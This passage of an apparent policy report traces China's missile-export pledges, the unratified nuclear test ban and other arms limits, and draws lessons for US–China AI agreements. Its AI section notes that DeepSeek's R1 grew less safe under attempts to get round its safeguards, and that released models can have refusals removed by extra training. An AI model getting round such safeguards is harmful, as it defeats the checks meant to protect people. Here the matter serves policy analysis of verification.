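In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions. It determined only that Pakistan had received M-11 components, although the CIA believed complete missiles had arrived. A finding of complete missiles would have required much harsher penalties. China denied the transfer and threatened to reconsider its pledge.

As inducements, the United States then approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions, which allowed two satellites to go to China. The talks made real progress only after June 1994, when President Clinton stopped linking China's trade status to its human rights record.

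In a joint statement with the United States on 4 October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. A missile counted if it could generate enough energy to do this, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertised combination of range and payload". That definition settled the argument over the M-11. In one respect the promise was stricter than the MTCR, because it banned such exports outright, while the regime's members commit only to a presumption of refusing them. The United States waived its sanctions on 1 November.

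The promise applied only to complete missiles, however, and Chinese companies turned to selling the means of making them. They supplied Pakistan with blueprints and equipment for a factory near Rawalpindi to produce a version of the M-11. Iran received machine tools, special steel, gyroscopes and test equipment for a missile with a range of 180 km, which was below the MTCR threshold, but Iranian engineers could use the same tools to build larger missiles.

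When American officials objected, Chinese officials replied that China had accepted the MTCR's guidelines and parameters but never its annex. Medeiros dates this reply to 1995, and the U.S. State Department dates it to October 1996. This position left China committed to restraint over a list of goods it didn't recognise. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001), reprinting an analysis from July 2000, still found it unclear whether China's restraint applied to components and technology.

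China also made two narrower promises. In 1997 it agreed to stop selling Iran two types of anti-ship cruise missile that were too small for the MTCR to cover. By then it had delivered about 150 of the 400 Iran had ordered. At a summit with Clinton in June 1998, it said it would prevent exports of equipment or technology that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable missiles. During the summit Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, a statement Beijing badly wanted. Yet by the end of the year Chinese firms were increasing their help to Pakistan's missile programmes, according to Gary Samore, who worked on the issue in the White House.

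### November 2000: assistance "in any way"

The third pledge was the broadest. On 21 November 2000 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, again defined by the 500 kg and 300 km figures. China would also publish a list of missile-related items, including those with civilian uses, and require a licence to export them. It would take special care over exports to countries developing such missiles, even of unlisted items. The full statement, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), does not mention the MTCR.

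On the same day, the United States waived the sanctions that its law required for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, which it had suspended that February, according to *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000). Washington had formally concluded, eight years after the M-11 shipment, that Chinese entities had sent Pakistan Category I items. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian recipients, which were already under heavy American restrictions, but not the Chinese suppliers.

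*China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2002), a briefing for Congress, describes reports that a Chinese state company, the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, sent Pakistan 12 shipments of components for its Shaheen missiles within months of the pledge. China denied the allegation. It also argued that the pledge didn't apply to contracts signed before November 2000, an issue the published text doesn't address. On 1 September 2001 the United States sanctioned the company and again stopped approving satellite launches.

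China published its missile export regulations in August 2002, together with a control list that closely resembled the MTCR annex. The regulations turned a diplomatic promise into domestic law, requiring exporters to obtain licences and including a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that might end up in a missile programme. But the U.S. State Department found in 2005 that China had no system for checking where approved exports ended up and had not taken adequate steps to prosecute violations. It concluded that Chinese items had reached Category I missile programmes in 2002 and 2003, contrary to the pledge of 2000.

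| Pledge | What China promised | What the United States gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | To follow the MTCR's original guidelines and parameters | Lifted the 1991 sanctions, which had blocked satellites and computers | Syrian sale cancelled; 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan |
| October 1994 | No ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of 500 kg and 300 km | Waived the 1993 sanctions | A missile factory for Pakistan; tools and parts for Iran |
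| November 2000 | No help "in any way" with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; export controls | Waived sanctions for past transfers; resumed satellite-launch licensing | Components to Pakistan; new sanctions in 2001; regulations in 2002 |

### What stopped and what continued

Official American reports indicate that China has stopped transferring complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service brief *China*. The brief also cites a State Department finding that Chinese entities were still supplying MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan in 2018. The edition dated 19 May 2026 draws the same distinction between complete systems and other goods, according to The Washington Times (2026). *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States sanctioned three entities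 in China in 2021 over goods similar to those supplied in 2018. In September 2026 the United States sanctioned 10 more people and entities, some in China and Hong Kong, for helping Iran's defence ministry obtain weapons and components, according to Al-Monitor's *US sanctions 10 over allegedly procuring weapons for Iran* (2026).

Almost all the evidence for these later transfers comes from the American government, which often can't publish its intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one edition of the annual report for offering little evidence. American intelligence has also been wrong about Chinese cargo, as in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.

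China rejects the accusations. After the U.S. State Department (2025) published its report on conduct in 2024, a Chinese spokesperson called the United States the biggest disruptor of the international arms control system (Xinhua, *US biggest disruptor to international arms control, nonproliferation system*, 2025). China's application to join the MTCR has not succeeded, and an official text carried by China Daily says only that China "maintains contacts" with the regime.

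The Chinese government's denials carry less weight because it has denied shipments it knew about. In 1987 an American official showed China's foreign minister satellite photographs of anti-ship missiles being loaded at a Chinese port and later unloaded from the same ship in Iran, and the minister still denied the sale. In 1999 the CIA publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the M-11s. American claims about the 1990s are therefore fairly well supported overall, though particular accusations, especially recent ones, are hard for outsiders to check.

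The end of complete-missile sales didn't necessarily leave Pakistan with fewer missiles. A factory can keep producing missiles beyond the 34 a country might buy, without further deliveries that could be intercepted. By helping Pakistan make missiles, China moved to a neighbouring activity that its pledge didn't clearly cover, as described in the previous section. Syria had a contract for the M-9 but never received the missiles under it, which is better evidence that the pledges worked.

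### Why the sales of complete missiles ended

Weaker demand and lower profits probably account for part of the decline in China's exports. The Iran–Iraq war ended in 1988, cheap Russian weapons flooded the market, and Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the weaknesses of Chinese arms. The Chinese government also limited profits on arms exports to 5 per cent, and Medeiros reports that many of the army's trading companies left the business for property and hotels. But China also gave up sales to willing buyers. Syria had already paid a deposit when China cancelled its contract, and Iran was still waiting for about 250 cruise missiles when China promised to stop deliveries.

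American pressure explains those two cases better. China cancelled the Syrian contract after Baker's negotiations, and agreed to stop the cruise missile sales just before President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington. The main pledges also came soon after sanctions or under threat of them. But the same pressure had much less effect on exports to Pakistan. Yuan (2002) wrote in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* that the evidence on whether sanctions had worked was inconclusive, though he thought the mixture of sanctions and rewards had had some effect. By his count, American presidents had granted 20 waivers since 1989 for satellites to fly on Chinese rockets.

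China also had its own reasons for restraint. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989 isolated the country, Deng Xiaoping needed better relations with Washington to revive his economic reforms. Satellite launches were more profitable and less risky than most missile deals. But arming Pakistan helped China to balance India, and the threat of missile exports gave it something to bargain with over Taiwan. Chinese officials also thought the MTCR was unfair. China had no part in drafting it, and it restricted the one weapon in which Chinese firms were competitive while leaving the United States free to sell strike aircraft.

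Pressure and self-interest are hard to separate, because sanctions and rewards work by changing what is in China's interest. China's behaviour when relations were bad offers a clue. In May 1999 NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China froze all missile export talks with the United States. Chinese help to Pakistan's missile programmes grew that year, but there is no report of China returning to sales of complete missiles. By then it probably had its own reasons not to sell them, or no customers worth the trouble. Its restraint over components had depended much more on relations with Washington.

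The pledges therefore probably stopped the Syrian sale and hastened the end of a trade that was already becoming less attractive. I think they had almost no effect on component exports before 2002, but that the export regulations of that year had some, since a licensing system gives honest companies a rule to follow and officials a legal reason to stop a shipment.

The record also gives some support to both sides of the argument about why states break their commitments. China's pledges were ambiguously worded and its government had weak control over exporters, both of which Chayes and Chayes emphasised as problems. In the early 1990s several Chinese exporters competed with one another, and some avoided fees by bypassing the agencies meant to supervise them. Better drafting and the 2002 regulations were sensible remedies for these problems. But Yuan also thought that China might sometimes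 choose not to enforce its commitments, either to keep something to bargain with or to answer an American affront. Clearer wording would hardly have stopped the M-11 shipment if its purpose was retaliation.

### Warheads in 1991 and satellites in 2022

Two other sets of pledges help show when a promise can work without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons (about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads) and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither government waited for a treaty or agreed to inspections. Both wanted to act quickly because the Soviet Union was breaking up and might lose control of its weapons.

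The two governments withdrew thousands of warheads, but nobody outside Russia knows how many the Soviet side eliminated. Russia has said it cut its stock of short-range weapons by three-quarters. Estimates of the original stock range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, so the cut could have been between 9,000 and 16,000 warheads. The gap of about 7,000 is more than three times the number of ground-launched warheads the United States promised to destroy. The U.S. State Department (2023) still covered these initiatives in its compliance report three decades later.

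In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such tests scatter debris that can hit other spacecraft. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 trackable fragments, and Russia's in 2021 more than 1,500. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the same pledge. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia voting against.

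This pledge required the United States to give up little, since it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008 and could still develop the weapons and test them without hitting anything. Its advantage is that other countries' radars would detect the debris from a breach, leaving little room to argue about whether a test had occurred. China's missile pledges lacked the shared urgency of 1991, and breaches of them were harder to detect.

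### What Chinese AI companies have promised

Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to decide what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. It also promised to publish a safety framework explaining this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. None was Chinese, although MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed the commitments after Zhipu. The commitments contain no penalty for failing to publish a policy. Zhipu may also have had little reason to seek American goodwill, since the US government had put it on an export blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military.

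In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their work, but they set no level of risk at which they would stop. DeepSeek included safety tests of its R1 model in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, and reported that the model became considerably less safe when users tried to get round its safeguards. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies can adopt parts of it but don't have to follow it.

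The argument over the M-11 suggests how a company might interpret a risk threshold. The company could test a model with its safeguards on and report that it refuses to help make a pathogen. If the company then lets anyone download the model, users can remove those safeguards with a little extra training. An "inherently capable" clause for AI would therefore count what a model can do after a skilled team has removed its refusals, given it suitable tools and tried hard to draw out its abilities. The clause should specify the tests, or at least who chooses them, because companies can otherwise pick tests their models will pass.

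An AI pledge needs to address components, which received too little attention in 1994. A company that promises not to release a dangerous model might still release the data and training methods that others need to build one, or a smaller model trained on the dangerous model's outputs. Listing every such item would be difficult, and a broad ban would stop much harmless research. Negotiators could start with a short list of the items that matter most for one named danger, review it every few months, and add a rule against knowingly helping anyone cross the threshold by other means.

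It also has to be clear who is making the promise. Zhipu's signature did not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which release some of China's most widely used models. A pledge by the Chinese government could cover all of them, but the missile record suggests that negotiators should ask at once which law or licence would make companies comply, and by what date. Beijing would ask American negotiators the same question, since American developers also write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. Either government should say whether its promise covers subsidiaries, foreign partners and models already released. Leaving this out could lead to a dispute like the one in 2001 over China's old contracts.

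Finally, the parties need to agree on what counts as a breach. As with the anti-satellite pledge, outsiders can check a promise about releasing models, since they can download and test whatever is released. A promise about what a company trains or uses internally is more like the promises of 1991, in that outsiders may never learn whether the company kept it. Where they can't see the conduct, they can at least ask for something visible by a fixed date, such as a published framework or test results. Zhipu's failure to publish was easy to establish because the Seoul commitments included a deadline.

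## Signed but unratified agreements: nuclear testing and arms limits

A state that signs a treaty takes on a legal duty, though a much smaller one than the treaty itself would impose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is the best case for judging how much that duty can achieve. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Yet it has a staffed organisation in Vienna and more than 300 monitoring facilities, and none of its 188 signatories has openly set off a nuclear explosion since signing.

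### What a signature requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the test ban, also quotes a second rule in the article. A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force has the same duty, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Since thirty years is hard to describe as anything but an undue delay, a literal reading might leave Britain and France, which have ratified the CTBT, less tightly bound than the United States and China, which have only signed it.

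Defeating a treaty's purpose is a much narrower idea than breaking its rules. If two countries sign a treaty to cut their missiles from 1,000 to 500, a signatory that keeps all 1,000 for another five years has probably not defeated the purpose, because it can still make the cuts later. A nuclear test cannot be undone, so there is a stronger case that it defeats the purpose of a test ban. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, removed most of the remaining doubt by stating jointly that a test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose" of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).

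Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't require a signatory to accept inspectors or report anything, and it names no court or committee to decide whether a signatory has broken it. The United States hasn't ratified the Convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law, rules that bind states through long and general practice.

A signatory can end its duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose by sending a short letter. President Clinton signed the International Criminal Court's founding treaty in December 2000, but in May 2002 the United States told the UN in three sentences that it did not intend to join, without giving advance notice or reasons. A state leaving the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty once it was in force would have to give six months' notice and name the extraordinary events that justified its departure.

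The United States has sent no such letter about the CTBT. When it voted against a UN resolution supporting the treaty in October 2025, it said it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". The Arms Control Association considers the United States still bound as a signatory, and the word "currently" supports that view. But it could be argued that years of declining to seek ratification, followed by that vote, already make clear that the United States does not intend to ratify.

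### An organisation for a treaty not in force

The CTBT can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Some established nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan or Israel stayed free to test, so the list included all three, and each of the 44 states gained a veto. Nine have not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

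| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |

Almost every other country supports the treaty. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), a notice from the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO.

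In November 1996, two months after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, its signatories met in New York and passed a separate resolution creating a Preparatory Commission to have the monitoring system ready on the day the ban took effect. The Commission's secretariat started work in 1997. Because the Commission's legal basis is that resolution, no holdout can block it by refusing to ratify the treaty.

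Countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it can still help fund its monitoring network, host stations and use the data. Every signatory belongs to the treaty's Preparatory Commission, votes in it and owes it an annual contribution based on the UN's scale of payments. The United States has traditionally paid the largest share, a little over a fifth. The treaty also assigns more than 30 monitoring facilities each to the United States and Russia, and about a dozen to China. Each station sends its readings to Vienna, where they are available to all signatories.

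As of July 2026, the CTBTO had certified 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities. Some host countries were slow, and China's first station was certified only around the start of 2017, two decades after China signed the treaty. In August 2019, after a deadly accident during a Russian missile test near the White Sea, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding shortfalls also threatened the monitoring.

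The largest gap in verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is on-site inspection, which can begin only when the treaty is in force. Any party could then request an inspection, and if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council agreed, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The treaty's formal procedure for making a state explain such an event is also unavailable until the treaty is in force.

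### What the stations can detect

The network uses four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations record waves through the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which help distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. About two weeks after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon.

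The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Three months earlier, in a statement with the same title, Floyd promised that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere" (Floyd, 2025). That claim was too broad, because smaller blasts can escape detection.

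The 500-tonne figure is a general detection limit. The limit can be lower at old test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with records of past explosions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes a 2020 study that put the limit at such sites as low as a few tons.

A state could also muffle a blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method experts call decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against rock, which carries much of the shock wave to distant sensors. In a chamber, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls and shakes them far less, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The United States tried this in 1966 by exploding a device with a 380-ton yield in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal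 was about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed device would have produced.

### The disputed event of June 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling, a technique that muffles the seismic signal. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing*, a second official, Christopher Yeaw, added on 23 February that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw called it a "probable explosion" and said it fitted neither mining nor an earthquake.

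The test-ban organisation could not confirm this. It first stated that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, as quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) reported that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the size at which it could identify a cause. The coordinates he gave put their estimated positions nearly 60 kilometres apart, while Yeaw described a single explosion.

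Independent seismologists were no more certain. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern that either an explosion or an earthquake could produce, and could not locate the source precisely, according to the Arms Control Association. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, found no event at the site in several geological databases. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, listed three possibilities: the event was below the network's detection threshold, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. China denied conducting the test, and its last acknowledged test was in 1996, ThePrint reported.

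A rough calculation shows what was at stake. For underground explosions in hard rock, seismologists use formulas of this kind:

Magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Magnitude 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT for a device packed tightly in rock. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the real yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. Both figures are rough because the formula is based on much larger explosions, but they are far enough apart to change what China could have learned.

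A 2002 National Academy of Sciences table, reprinted by the Arms Control Association, lists what states could achieve with nuclear tests of different sizes. With tests below 10 tonnes, an experienced nuclear state could check the design of a small, simple bomb. With tests between 10 tonnes and 1 or 2 kilotons, it could partly develop a primary, the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb. The Arms Control Association argues that very small tests would bring China, Russia or the United States no significant military benefit. This argument is more convincing for a 5-tonne test than for a 400-tonne one. The Academy's 2012 study is more reassuring, since it judged that even these states would need several tests of many kilotons before deploying strategic weapons well beyond their experience. Tests of that size would be very hard to hide.

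If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection within days of the event. US officials made the accusation public more than five years later, when much of the evidence was probably gone. Most governments can neither confirm nor dismiss the accusation.

### Did the treaty stop testing?

Eight countries carried out 2,056 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017, by the Arms Control Association's count. The United States conducted 1,030, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45. All but 10 took place before the CTBT opened for signature, so the rate fell from about 40 a year to one every three years.

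India carried out two of those 10 tests, Pakistan two and North Korea six. None of the three had signed the treaty. This is almost a textbook case of screening, in which the states that meant to test stayed out. The signatories' perfect public record is therefore weaker evidence that the treaty restrained them than it seems.

The established nuclear powers had also stopped testing before they signed. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, France in January 1996 and China in July 1996. The halts began after protesters in Kazakhstan forced the closure of the main Soviet test site, and Moscow announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991. Campaigners then persuaded the US Congress to pass a matching halt, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. Clinton extended it in 1993 and opened talks on a permanent ban.

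France and China kept testing while diplomats negotiated the treaty, and stopped as it neared completion. They probably stopped when they did more because a ban was coming than because they had lost interest in testing.

Testing also became less useful to the countries that had done most of it. The United States replaced tests with a programme of computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of ageing warheads to check its arsenal. It also permits subcritical experiments, which compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty's main negotiators agreed to allow these experiments. Brandon Williams, who now runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the Senate at his 2025 confirmation hearing that he "would not advise" testing.

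The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months to prepare a simple demonstration explosion, and that a fully instrumented one could take 36 months or more and cost several hundred million dollars. Resuming nuclear testing would probably also help rivals. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to respond with their own tests and use them to catch up on American knowledge.

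That reasoning applies far better to the United States, which had conducted 1,030 tests, than to China, which had conducted 45. China gave up more by stopping, so its restraint is better evidence that the ban constrained somebody. This makes the 2020 allegation that China has tested secretly especially important, because if it is true, China is no longer the best example of the treaty's influence.

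A 1992 US law banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India did so in May 1998. For the 28 years since, the American halt has rested on policy and the US signature on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty rather than on domestic law.

The treaty probably hastened the last French and Chinese tests, and has since made it more embarrassing to resume testing. Its monitoring network may be its larger contribution. A government considering a large secret test has to assume that other countries will know about it within hours, and a government tempted to test because it suspects a rival of testing can check the data first.

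### Three blows to the ban

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Opponents doubted that the weapons laboratories could keep the arsenal reliable without tests, and that the unfinished monitoring network could detect secret tests. Both doubts are much weaker today, but no president has brought the treaty back to a vote. Democratic presidents have supported ratification and Republican ones have not, and in 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek it. This record is a reason to doubt that technical progress will bring about an American ratification.

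Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. In October 2023 its parliament withdrew that ratification, citing the American failure to ratify, and Russian officials warned that Russia would be ready to test if the United States did. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that Russia remains a signatory and has kept its domestic laws implementing the treaty. The withdrawal in effect put Russia in the same legal position as the United States. Russia's monitoring stations remained part of the treaty's network, and it announced no test.

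Russia's 2023 withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was more than symbolic. For 23 years Russia had accepted a stronger commitment than the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it, and that commitment was easy to withdraw when relations collapsed. One state's refusal to ratify reduces a treaty's safety value, though the effect may appear decades later, in another state's conduct.

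The third setback came on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced, hours before meeting Xi Jinping, that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was initially unclear outside the administration what he meant. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that he meant subcritical experiments, which the CTBT allows. On 31 October, the United States cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution on the treaty, with 174 countries in favour.

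In a more worrying speech in February 2026, DiNanno alleged that both Russia and China had carried out explosive tests. The charge against Russia dates from 2019, when the head of an American intelligence agency said Russia was "probably" exceeding the zero-yield standard but, when pressed by a reporter, spoke only of its capability. If Washington believes both rivals are carrying out tiny explosions, "an equal basis" could mean doing the same. Such tests would break the ban as its main negotiators understand it, and the network would probably not detect them.

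No country had openly broken the ban by 9 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody had independently confirmed the American charges. NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September to improve detection of decoupled tests. In October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

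### Arms limits without a treaty in force

The CTBT is unusual in having its own organisation. Other arms agreements have had to survive outside the law with much less.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and both governments said they would observe that limit from March 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. It then spent years in what Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* calls "Senate limbo", while American officials argued over whether Moscow was cheating. The dispute arose partly because the rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so analysts who relied on Nevada's figures overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. Joint experiments in 1988 helped settle the argument, and the treaty entered into force in December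 1990 with much stronger verification provisions. The unratified limit had worked for 14 years, but for most of that time it also led to accusations that neither side could resolve.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set a limit of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers for each country, to fall later to 2,250. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the treaty. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he ordered a missile submarine dismantled so that a new one wouldn't put the United States over one of the treaty's limits.

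The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed SALT II, and it never cut them to 2,400 because that obligation depended on the treaty entering into force. Signing therefore only froze the competition roughly where it stood. The freeze ended in November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits after accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The treaty's term had already run out on the last day of 1985. SALT II lasted as long as it did partly because, as Downs and colleagues argued, it required little beyond what the two countries had already planned.

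New START was ratified but, like the unratified agreements, is not in force now. It took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply to it, because that article covers only treaties that have not yet entered into force.

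Moscow had offered to keep New START's main limits voluntarily for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August. In late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In November the CSTO, a Russian-led alliance, expressed regret that nobody had taken up Moscow's offer, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

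Either country may still be below the old limits. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check.

| Agreement | Time without legal force | What both sides did | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 to 1990 | Said they would stay under 150 kilotons | Seismic stations, with disputed readings |
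| SALT II | 1979 to 1986, when the US left the limits | Froze some forces; the Soviet cuts never came | Satellites and other national intelligence |
| CTBT | 1996 to now | No acknowledged test by a signatory | International network, without inspections |
| New START after expiry | February 2026 to now | Reported informal restraint for six months | National intelligence only |

### What an AI agreement could copy

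The Preparatory Commission is the easiest feature to copy. If the United States and China signed an AI agreement, a separate resolution adopted the same day could create a technical office with a budget, staff and initial tasks. Even if the United States never ratified the agreement, which might take 67 Senate votes, the office could test released models, collect accident reports and share its results with every signatory. A signatory would have something to lose by leaving, because it would pay for and host some of the work and its experts would see results that outsiders didn't.

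Negotiators should avoid the 44-state rule but address the concern behind it, which is that neither Washington nor Beijing will want to be bound while the other is free. A treaty could require both to ratify, along with a modest number of other states, before it takes effect. This would avoid giving a veto to dozens of countries that have no frontier developers. The treaty could also have signatories apply the main rule provisionally, though that can create heavier duties than governments expect. Russia signed an energy treaty on such terms in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. American and Chinese lawyers will remember the case, so the treaty should specify which articles apply provisionally.

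Article 18 would protect some AI rules much better than others. Releasing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) resembles a nuclear test, because it can't be undone once people have copied them. A joint statement like the one in 2016 could declare that such a release would defeat the agreement's purpose. A limit on computing power is more like the missile cuts in SALT II. A government that let its companies exceed the limit for a year could say that they would comply once the treaty was in force, but by then the companies would already have the models they trained above the limit.

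The seismic network has no good equivalent for most AI work, because a training run doesn't unavoidably send a signal across borders as an explosion does. Satellites can find a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't show what its chips are computing. An unratified AI agreement, like a company's pledge, would therefore be easiest to verify where it covers public releases. Rules about secret training would raise suspicions that no one could settle, as the test ban does for explosions below 500 tonnes.

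Stopping the training of larger models would also be harder than stopping nuclear tests. The nuclear powers stopped testing when they already had reliable weapons, and the United States could use simulations instead. A company that stops training larger models has no comparable substitute, and its competitors may overtake it within months. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, a signature alone would rarely prevent violations when the incentive to violate is that strong. A narrower ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens would cost developers less, since they could still sell supervised access.

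The agreement should also have no single expiry date. SALT II and New START both reached their expiry dates while the two governments were arguing over what should come next. AI measurements go out of date within a year or two, so technical limits need regular replacement. But the central prohibition could stay in place until a state formally ended it, and old limits could continue until negotiators agreed on new ones. Reagan's formula of showing restraint for as long as the other side did would suit both governments. It requires a way to find out what the other side is doing, and after Lop Nur it would be wise to agree on one before the first accusation. The parties could promise at signature to answer questions about a suspicious event within a fixed number of days, and to invite a small technical team if the answer did not settle the matter.

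## Observer status: what attending without a vote gives each side

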